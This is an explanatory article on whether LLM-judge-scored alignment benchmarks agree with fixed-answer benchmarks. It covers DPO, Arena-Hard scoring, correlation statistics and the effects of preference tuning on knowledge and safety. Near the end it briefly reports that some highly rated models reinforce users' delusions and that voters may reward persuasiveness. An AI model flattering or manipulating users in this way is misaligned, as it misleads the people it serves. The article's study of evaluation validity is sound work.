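# Do gains on judge-scored alignment benchmarks show up in ground-truth measures?

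## What is a judge-scored benchmark, and what is it compared with?

A judge-scored benchmark gives a language model a set of open-ended requests and has a second model, the LLM judge, mark the answers. The judge either grades each answer or picks the better of two, and its verdicts add up to a score. The comparison is with fixed-answer benchmarks, in which every item has a correct answer, or a condition that a program can check, that the test's makers set in advance. Since 2023 many researchers have relied on judge-scored benchmarks to show that a new training method produces a better assistant. Finding out whether the same models also gain in knowledge, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety takes both kinds of test.

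### From text predictor to assistant

After its initial training, a language model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training after this point, which turns the model into an assistant. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference optimization, they show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and train it to produce the preferred kind more often. People or another language model mark the better answer.

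Both the training and the judging lean on one piece of statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor a strength $s$ and sets the chance that $a$ beats $b$ at

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}} = \sigma(s_a - s_b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference in strength matters.

In the older recipe for preference optimization, developers first fit a separate reward model, whose outputs play the part of these strengths for individual answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the assistant toward high-reward answers without letting it drift far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the reward model. The best solution to that constrained problem has a known form, which they rearranged so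 that the reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the shared term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln \sigma(\beta \ln \rho_w - \beta \ln \rho_l)\bigr], \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

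Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one; $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy (normally the SFT model), and $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy. The ratio $\rho_w$ is how many times as likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. Before the first update the two models are identical, so both logs are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly produce larger updates. *A Survey of Direct Preference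 Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the method's advantages.

The formula has no term for whether $y_w$ is true. Truth matters only to the extent that it influenced whoever labeled the pair, and the same holds for a judge's verdicts.

### How Arena-Hard-Auto produces a score

Judges came into use because open-ended questions have no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that users strongly preferred chat-tuned models to the base models they were built on, but tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, could not effectively distinguish the two. Human ratings could measure this preference, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

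Feuer and colleagues took nearly all their judge scores from one benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. Its prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a visitor types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models, votes, and only then learns which models they were (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). According to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the developers used software to sort 200,000 of these queries into more than 4,000 topics, and had language models check each prompt against seven criteria, such as specificity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy. They kept 250 topics whose prompts met an average of at least six criteria, and drew two prompts from each. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are technical problems. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025) call this selection pipeline BenchBuilder in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*.

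The judge receives each prompt with two answers, one from the model under test and one from a baseline model. In the original version, the baseline was OpenAI's GPT-4-0314 and the judge was GPT-4-1106-preview. The judge is instructed to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates with it and correct any mistakes. It is also told to weigh helpfulness, relevance and concision, as well as creativity where the prompt calls for it. The judge has no answer key, so its only reference for finding errors is its own answer.

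The judge gives one of five verdicts: A much better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, or B much better. It then compares the same pair in reverse order, because judges tend to favour an answer for where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of near-identical answers, it returned the same verdict after a swap only 65% of the time. Judging 500 prompts in both orders gives 1,000 judgments per model.

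According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win. LMSYS chose to penalize big losses more because doing so separated models better. An invented tally of ten prompts, judged in both orders, shows the arithmetic.

| Verdict | Judgments | Wins for new model | Wins for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model much better | 4 | 12 | 0 |
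| New model slightly better | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tie | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Baseline slightly better | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Baseline much better | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 13 |

The new model has 19 of the 32 weighted wins, a win rate of 59.4%. In a Bradley-Terry model with the baseline's strength fixed at zero, the new model's strength is $\ln(19/13) = 0.38$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ converts back to 59.4%. The baseline always scores 50%.

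LMSYS computes the interval with the bootstrap. It randomly draws as many judgments as the original set contains, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. It does this 100 times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. With twenty judgments, the interval would run very roughly from 36 to 83. With a thousand in the same proportions, treated as independent, it would narrow to about three points either side of the score. That is close to the interval on the real leaderboard for Claude 3 Opus, which scored 60.4 with an interval from 57.1 to 62.8.

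That interval accounts only for chance in the draw of judgments. If a milder judge had picked the same winner in every pair but called the four strong wins in the tally slight ones, the new model would have 11 of 24 weighted wins, or 46%, and fall below the baseline. Judges differ in a similar way in practice. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus called an answer significantly better much less often than GPT-4 Turbo did, and Yi-34B-Chat scored 23.1 under the GPT-4 judge and 46.6 under Claude. Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of the pipeline one at a time and found that the baseline and the wording of the judge's instructions mattered most.

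Yorke describes a newer version of the benchmark, 2.0, whose official judge is Gemini 2.5 with style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting. GPT-4.1 is an alternative judge. Results from 2024 come from the older version.

Two other judge-scored benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, come up often. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades each turn out of 10. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write baseline answers to 805 instructions and to compare them with the new model's answers. The win rate is the average probability GPT-4 Turbo gives to preferring the new model's answer.

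The developers of all three checked them against human preference. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. This is good evidence that judges predict votes. LMSYS once called Chatbot Arena's results "ground truth", which fits when the goal is to predict votes, but in the stricter sense ground truth is the correct answer or label, regardless of what people prefer. Dubois and colleagues more cautiously call the Arena a "silver standard" and warn that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities such as factuality.

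### Scoring against a fixed answer

Fixed-answer tests take three main forms. In exact-match tests, which suit mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. In multiple-choice tests, the program calculates the share of questions on which the model picked the right option. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has about 12,000 such questions. Instruction-following tests make requests that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The usual example is IFEval, which has about 540 prompts. Such a program cannot tell whether an essay that meets the minimum word count is any good, so researchers introduced judges to assess quality.

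Feuer and colleagues assembled 19 existing fixed-answer benchmarks into SOS-Bench and grouped them under three aims for assistants: honest, helpful and harmless. Tests of world knowledge stand for honesty, tests of instruction following for helpfulness, and tests of safety for harmlessness. Knowledge and honesty are the most loosely linked of these pairs. They argue that a model cannot give true answers without the relevant knowledge, which is fair, but a model with that knowledge can still give false ones. They count model A as better aligned than model B only if A is better on all three. Under this definition, a method that improves safety but reduces knowledge makes a model neither better nor worse aligned, so someone has to decide which matters more.

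Unlike accuracy, a win rate depends on the baseline model it is measured against. Changing the baseline can reorder models, because preferences between texts can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A). A benchmark with 500 prompts spread over many fields also has only a few on any one subject.

### How many papers relied on judges alone

Researchers often claimed more about their new methods than that the judge preferred them. Feuer and colleagues quote abstracts with claims of better reasoning, more accurate responses and less harm, though the papers reported mainly or only preference scores. Of the 19 academic works on post-training from 2022 to 2024 in their table, 8 reported only judge scores in the main text, and another 3 reported only preference comparisons of some kind.

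Seven of the ten works from 2024 relied on judges alone, compared with one of the nine from 2022 and 2023. In *MisMo*, a December 2024 workshop version of the study, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues similarly contrast later work with the field's founding papers, which predate ChatGPT and came with extensive evaluations. The table lists methods the team had reason to examine, so the proportions may not hold for the whole literature. It also leaves out appendices, where some of the eight papers counted as relying on judges alone may have fixed-answer results.

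### Three meanings of "track"

Feuer and colleagues write that preference benchmarks "do not track" established ones. This could mean that the two kinds of benchmark rank models differently, that a training step changes one score but not the other, or that the judge fails to pick the correct answer on a single item. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be true without the others.

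Ranking is a matter of correlation across models. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it reaches 1 whenever two tests put the models in the same order, even if the gaps between scores differ. Dubois and colleagues preferred Spearman for comparing AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena because the relationship between win probabilities and Arena ratings is not linear. LMSYS objects that Spearman ignores uncertainty. Across 20 leading models, MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the Arena. LMSYS then took only the pairs of models that the Arena separates with confidence, and scored MT-Bench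 +1 for confidently ranking a pair the same way, −1 for confidently ranking it the opposite way, and 0 for not separating it with confidence. MT-Bench averaged 0.26 on this measure.

A correlation across models is also weak evidence of how training changes any one model. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, on increasing amounts of chat data to make versions of Vicuna-7B. They reported MMLU as a percentage, TruthfulQA (a test of resistance to common falsehoods) as a fraction and MT-Bench as a score out of 10.

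| Model | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (single) | 184 million | 44.1 | 0.30 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |

Training on about 3,000 conversations more than doubled the judge's score on MT-Bench and added two points on MMLU. Training on the other 365 million tokens added ten points on MMLU but barely changed the judge's score. TruthfulQA has fixed answers, but its results were more like MT-Bench's, so the difference is not simply between judge-scored and fixed-answer tests. Yet across all ten models that Zheng and colleagues list, MMLU and MT-Bench have a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a Spearman correlation of 0.68. Much of that correlation comes from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are far ahead on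 both tests. Without them, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.33. When models differ widely in ability, two tests can correlate strongly even if a given kind of training changes scores on only one of them.

Zheng and colleagues give an example of how GPT-4 judges a single item. A user asks two models how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. The base model repeats itself, while Vicuna-13B gives three examples, and GPT-4 calls Vicuna's response relevant and accurate. However, one of those examples says bond buying may push mortgage rates up, when it usually pushes them down. GPT-4 very likely chose the better answer, but its verdict is no evidence that the answer was right. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges item by item on a larger scale. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the Arena-Hard judge scored 56.6 overall, not far above chance.

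A judge that weak can still rank models correctly if its error rate is the same whichever model is right. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts only model A is right on 320 and only model B on 120, and that the judge picks the correct answer in 57% of these 440 cases, regardless of which model gave it. On average, A wins 234 and B wins 206. But if the judge is biased toward B's style, it might pick the correct answer 90% of the time when that answer is B's and 45% when it is A's. Its overall accuracy is still 57%, but B wins by 284 to 156.

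Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as judge repeatedly on the same answers with the same instructions. The verdict changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other. More judgments will average out this kind of noise, but a consistent preference for one model's writing style will stay in the score however many prompts the benchmark has.

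## Do judge-scored and fixed-answer benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Judge-scored and fixed-answer benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order when the models differ widely in ability. They appear to agree less about the leading models at any given time, but the comparison behind that claim covers only eight models, so it is hard to say how much less.

### Eight leading models of 2024

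Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight top-performing models on four benchmarks. Two of these, HELM and LiveBench, score responses against fixed answers. HELM is a large test suite from Stanford. LiveBench has about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following, and its developers regularly replace questions so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The other two benchmarks measure preference, using an LLM judge in Arena-Hard-Auto and human voters in Chatbot Arena.

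| Benchmarks compared | Pearson correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Each benchmark agrees most with the other benchmark of the same type, judge-scored or fixed-answer. The judge's scores also agree less with the fixed-answer results than the human votes do.

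The correlations come from the paper, while the intervals follow from the number of models. Correlations near 1 have a lopsided error, so the usual method first stretches the scale with the Fisher transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $n = 8$, the standard error is 0.447, and 1.96 times that is 0.877. A correlation of 0.40 becomes $z = 0.424$, with an interval from −0.453 to 1.300, which converts back to correlations from −0.42 to 0.86. The data are therefore compatible with HELM and Arena-Hard ranking leading models in nearly the same order, or with a moderate tendency to rank them in opposite orders. Any correlation between 0.70 and 0.86 lies inside all six intervals.

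Checking whether intervals overlap is an imprecise test here, though, because the same eight models appear in every row. Williams's test accounts for this when comparing two correlations that share a benchmark. For HELM's closer agreement with LiveBench than with Arena-Hard, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the two correlations were equal) is about 0.02. For Arena-Hard's closer agreement with Chatbot Arena than with LiveBench, it is about 0.24. So there is some evidence that the fixed-answer tests agree more with each other than with the preference tests, but little evidence that the preference tests agree more with each other than with the fixed-answer tests. Both calculations assume the eight models are a random sample, but they come from a list of top performers.

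Feuer and colleagues looked for the same split on a larger scale using BenchBench, a software package and leaderboard introduced in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024). BenchBench combines a chosen group of benchmarks into one reference ranking and correlates every benchmark with it. It then reports a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a benchmark's agreement with the reference is above or below average. With four fixed-answer collections as the reference, the top score was 2.2 and the best preference benchmark scored 0.69. With four preference benchmarks as the reference, the top score was 1.8 and the best fixed-answer benchmark scored 1.4.

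The first result fits the idea that judge-scored and fixed-answer benchmarks rank models differently. The second fits it poorly, since at least one fixed-answer benchmark agreed with the preference group almost as closely as any benchmark did. Even a Z-score of 0.69 is better than average. Z-scores are relative, though, so neither result shows how strong the underlying correlations were.

### Wider sets of models agree more closely

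*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) compared some of the same benchmarks over a wider group of models. It tested 40 models, with sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and each comparison used those that also had scores on the other benchmark. LiveBench scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.88 with Arena-Hard, whereas Feuer and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with this one, had found 0.65 and 0.51. Both of the higher figures lie within the intervals in the table above.

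Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) found an even closer match with *MixEval*, a fixed-answer test designed to rank models as human voters do. They trained a model to find user queries in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected about two million. They then matched queries from this collection to the most similar questions in 18 existing fixed-answer benchmarks. The matched questions form MixEval, which has 4,000 questions, and a harder subset of 1,000 called MixEval-Hard. GPT-3.5 Turbo grades each reply by checking it against the stored answer, but it never decides which of two replies is better. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard.

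That is strong evidence that rankings from fixed answers and human preference are related. But the models in the study range from GPT-4o to MPT-7B-Chat, a small open model that got fewer than half of MixEval's questions right. Almost any test would rank GPT-4o above MPT-7B-Chat.

Statisticians call the effect range restriction. It is also why MMLU and MT-Bench agreed much less without GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the comparison: once the large gaps in ability are gone, each test's peculiarities make up more of the variation. When the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, a correlation of $r$ in the wide group becomes

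$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

in the narrow one, where $u$ is the narrow group's standard deviation divided by the wide group's. To bring 0.91 down to 0.65, $u$ has to be 0.39. To bring 0.88 down to 0.51, it has to be 0.32.

Ratios of that size are realistic. Ni and colleagues list Chatbot Arena ratings for 34 of their models. The standard deviation of these ratings is about 84 points for all 34 models and about 35 for the eight that did best on MixEval-Hard, so $u$ is 0.41. The Pearson correlations with the Arena ratings, calculated from the paper's results, fall roughly as the formula predicts.

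| Models | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Top eight, predicted by the formula | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Top eight, actual | 0.55 | 0.85 |

MixEval was built to agree with Chatbot Arena and does so very well overall, but the correlation is only 0.55 among eight leading models. Feuer and colleagues' 0.65 for LiveBench does not look unusually low by comparison. Harder questions seem to raise the correlation, probably because the best models have little room to differ on MixEval, where the top three all score about 88.

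Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern in an analysis of more than 50 benchmarks. Benchmarks agreed less on models of neighbouring rank than on models picked at random, and two benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, both preference benchmarks, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. They advise using at least ten models, sampled at random from the whole range.

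Range restriction cannot be the whole explanation, however. It affects all six of Feuer and colleagues' correlations, yet LiveBench and HELM still correlate at 0.94 on the same eight models. Noise cannot account for much of the difference either. It does limit how closely benchmarks can agree, as Perlitz and colleagues point out, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the measurement noise in leaderboard scores as substantial. But LiveBench and HELM could hardly correlate at 0.94 if either were very noisy, and the two preference benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.81.

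A rough correction for both effects is to divide the average correlation between the two kinds of benchmark (0.56) by the geometric mean of the correlations within each kind (0.87), which gives 0.64. This suggests that fixed-answer and preference benchmarks measured overlapping but distinct things for leading models in 2024, though eight models are too few to be sure.

The relevant figure depends on the use. A buyer choosing between a frontier model and a small one can trust either kind of test, but a researcher claiming that a new training method has improved a model is usually comparing versions of one base model, which span a very narrow range. Ni and colleagues ran the base versions of their chat models on MixEval and found a correlation of 0.95 between base and chat scores, so most of the differences in their ranking existed before post-training.

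### The questions or the grading?

LiveBench and Arena-Hard use different questions as well as different grading methods. MixEval was designed on the theory that the questions matter more, and Ni and colleagues report several results that support this. Of 13 general benchmarks, 10 correlated above 0.5 with Chatbot Arena, but only one of 8 specialized benchmarks did. MBPP, a test of short programs, had a correlation of 0.28 with the Arena but 0.83 with HumanEval, another programming test. MBPP and HumanEval both use fixed criteria, so MBPP's low correlation with the Arena probably has more to do with subject than with grading.

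They also compared each of ten benchmarks in their pool with the subset of its questions that matched real queries. In all ten cases, the matched subset agreed better with Chatbot Arena. The correlation rose by more than 40% for four of the benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The kind of question and the stored answers stayed the same, so only the selection of questions differed.

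Ni and colleagues took scores for existing benchmarks from public leaderboards that cover different sets of models. If they did so for this comparison, range restriction could account for part of the rise. A better control is a mixture with the same number of questions from each benchmark as MixEval, but chosen at random. It agreed with the Arena clearly less well than MixEval did.

Topic alone does not explain the pattern either. BoolQ's questions come from Google searches and resemble what people ask online, yet the full benchmark's correlation with the Arena was only 0.37, compared with 0.78 for GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics problems. Ni and colleagues suspect that difficulty is part of the explanation.

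In nearly the opposite experiment, Feuer and colleagues kept Arena-Hard's grading but replaced its mostly technical prompts with questions from popular non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the order of the models barely changed. It changed more when they varied the baseline or the judge's instructions. They conclude that a judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject, which they consider a danger in fields that need specialized knowledge, such as medicine, or have their own style conventions, such as law.

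The two experiments are compatible. Fixed-answer rankings seem to depend a good deal on which questions the test contains, and judge rankings much less. This may be because the judge responds to features that all of a model's answers share, such as tone and layout. But a model that is better at everything would also keep its place when the questions change. Feuer and colleagues' judging experiments included models as far apart as OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, and several GPT models. If the question swap used a similar set, a stable order is unsurprising for the same reason as MixEval's 0.96.

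The exceptions in White and colleagues' comparison more directly suggest that grading affects the rankings. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did substantially better on Arena-Hard, where the judge was also a GPT-4 model, than on LiveBench. White and colleagues attribute this to the known bias of judges towards answers from their own model family. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Chatbot Arena than on LiveBench. White and colleagues suggest this may be because voters liked the style, but they did not test this.

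None of these studies fully separates the two causes. To do that, a study would have to score the same answers both with a judge and against an answer key.

### A common factor, and where preference fits

Newer studies analyse many benchmarks at once to estimate how many separate abilities the scores reflect. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, merges 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, applies principal component analysis to an earlier version of the data. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, so a model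 that did well on one tended to do well on the rest.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger common factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark's loading, meaning its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76. If two benchmarks share only this factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so any two of these benchmarks should correlate at 0.58 or more.

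Actual correlations between pairs of benchmarks are consistent with this. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Chatbot Arena's correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the two fixed-answer tests are about what we would expect between two fixed-answer tests on different subjects, and they come from a narrower group of models. Arena-Hard's correlations of 0.51 and 0.40 are lower, but with only eight models the difference could easily be chance.

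Comparing a wide range of models inflates these newer correlations too. Epoch AI's data for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* partly attributes some high correlations to such wide ranges on benchmarks where current models' scores differ, including METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

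Epoch AI contrasts two possible explanations for the common factor, a "deep" one in which a single underlying ability drives all the scores, and a "contingent" one in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both cases. A weaker second component offers a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks (carrying out work over many steps with software tools) but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. Epoch AI interprets this as reflecting Anthropic's priorities, but notes that the component is only borderline significant.

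If the deep view is right, a real gain on a judge-scored benchmark should also show up on other benchmarks. On the contingent view, preference scores and fixed-answer scores have risen together because companies worked on both, so a training method that targets only preference may not improve knowledge or accuracy.

The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's main component cover science, mathematics, coding and reasoning. None is a preference leaderboard, so the component mainly shows how far capability tests agree with one another. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduces a large set of benchmark results to eight underlying skills and compares them with Chatbot Arena ratings, though for only 13 models. The average of the eight skills correlated with the ratings, but the strength of the correlation varied across individual skills and tests. It was strong for GSM8K and weak for GPQA,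 a set of graduate-level science questions. Instruction following and social and ethical judgment won votes only when a visitor's prompt called for them.

That last result matters particularly for safety, because a leaderboard can track general capability quite well and still reveal little about how a model handles harmful requests if few visitors make any. Drawing on earlier research, *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly describes preference-based evaluation as only a weak constraint on factual correctness, honesty and safety.

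For models from 2025 onward, direct evidence on preference leaderboards is scarcer than evidence on the common factor. The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring?* accepts that ratings on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) still correlate with other benchmarks but questions whether they will continue to. It suggests that voters may reward persuasiveness when a question has no clear answer. It cites many models with surprisingly high ratings that do badly on Spiral-Bench, a test of whether a model reinforces a user's delusions. These selected examples could occur even if the overall correlation remained high.

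## Does preference tuning raise fixed-answer scores as much as judge scores?

In the main controlled test, preference tuning raised judge scores far more than fixed-answer scores. Feuer and colleagues measured three assistants built on the same base model before and after preference optimization. Judge scores rose sharply and world knowledge scores fell for all three. Safety scores rose clearly for one, and changes in instruction following were small enough to be due to chance. Because they compared each model with its own earlier version, large differences in ability between models don't affect the result.

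### Three models before and after DPO

All three assistants started from Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024. Each first learned from a different SFT dataset: Tulu (about 330,000 examples), Magpie (450,000) or UltraChat (200,000). Each then went through DPO on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes UltraFeedback as containing several models' answers to each prompt, with ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness.

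| SFT dataset | Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| | SFT and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| | Change | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| | SFT and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| | Change | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
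| | SFT and DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| | Change | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Feuer and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±0.5 for world knowledge, ±3.5 for instruction following and ±0.3 for safety, but none for Arena-Hard. The interval for a difference between two independent scores is √2 times as wide, so a change is distinguishable from chance if it exceeds about 0.7 points in world knowledge, 5 in instruction following or 0.4 in safety. All three losses in world knowledge exceed that threshold, but none of the changes in instruction following do. In safety, Magpie's gain is well above the threshold, UltraChat's is slightly above it and Tulu's roughly equals it.

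For instruction following, this is only weak evidence that DPO has no effect, because SOS-Bench has just 740 questions of this kind, compared with 22,550 for world knowledge and 129,090 for safety. DPO could have raised or lowered instruction-following scores by several points without the test detecting it.

The intervals also don't account for chance in training. Two groups trained Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, and their models averaged 18.5 and 14.1 on LiveBench. That difference is larger than the change DPO made to world knowledge in any of the three cases. The two differences are not directly comparable because LiveBench is a small part of SOS-Bench, but the gap between the groups is a reason not to rely on changes of a point or two. The losses of knowledge are more convincing because they occurred in all three runs, although those runs share a base model and a preference dataset.

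Feuer and colleagues describe DPO's improvements as much smaller than those from SFT and often not significant, but that description fits Magpie's safety gain poorly. Magpie had the lowest safety score after SFT, and DPO raised it from 43.9 to 48.9, the largest fixed-answer change in the table. The Tulu model still scored higher on safety without DPO than Magpie did with it.

The world knowledge category includes tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, so a lower score need not mean that the model lost facts. The reported intervals match those for a single pool of all the questions in a category, which suggests that larger tests count for more in the category score. If so, BBQ, a test of social stereotypes with 58,500 questions, makes up 45% of the safety score.

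Win rate and accuracy are measured in different units, so comparing their gains requires a common scale. One rough choice is the gap between the best and worst of the three SFT models on each measure. DPO's average gain was 86% of that gap on Arena-Hard, 30% in safety and 3% in instruction following. Its average loss in world knowledge was 67% of the gap. A loss of one or two points in world knowledge is sizable, because the choice of SFT dataset changed that score by only 2.3 points.

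Gains in win rate are also hard to compare when models start from different levels, because a model that starts near zero has to improve a great deal to gain a few points. Magpie gained almost three times as many points as Tulu on Arena-Hard, but the weighted odds of beating the baseline rose a little over threefold for both, from 0.045 to 0.14 for Tulu and from 0.22 to 0.69 for Magpie. UltraChat's odds rose by a factor of only 1.6, which may reflect an error in the table.

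### Other preference methods

Feuer and colleagues also tried four alternatives to DPO on the UltraChat model, using the same preference data. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists their formulas side by side. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and penalizes the model for overshooting or falling short. R-DPO adds a term that weakens the training signal when the preferred answer is longer. KTO needs only single answers marked as good or bad, not pairs. ORPO uses no frozen reference copy of the model. It continues ordinary SFT on the preferred answers and adds a term that lowers the odds of the rejected ones.

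| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.36 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

Every method at least doubled the Arena-Hard score, but none improved on the SFT model in all three fixed-answer categories. Feuer and colleagues single out ORPO as better than DPO, and it had the best scores for knowledge and instruction following. But those gains are within the margin of error, and its safety score fell by 4.8 points, about as much as Magpie gained from DPO.

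Across the six rows, Arena-Hard scores have a Pearson correlation of −0.71 with world knowledge, −0.59 with instruction following and 0.00 with safety. Taken at face value, the methods that raised the judge's score more also tended to lower knowledge and instruction following more, while their effect on safety was unrelated to their effect on the judge's score.

However, six rows are too few to support firm conclusions. Using the Fisher transformation, the correlations' 95% intervals are −0.97 to 0.23 for knowledge, −0.95 to 0.43 for instruction following and −0.81 to 0.81 for safety, and all three include zero. The highest and lowest instruction-following scores differ by only 4.3 points, less than the 5 points needed to distinguish two models with confidence. The rows also aren't independent, since five of them are variations on the first.

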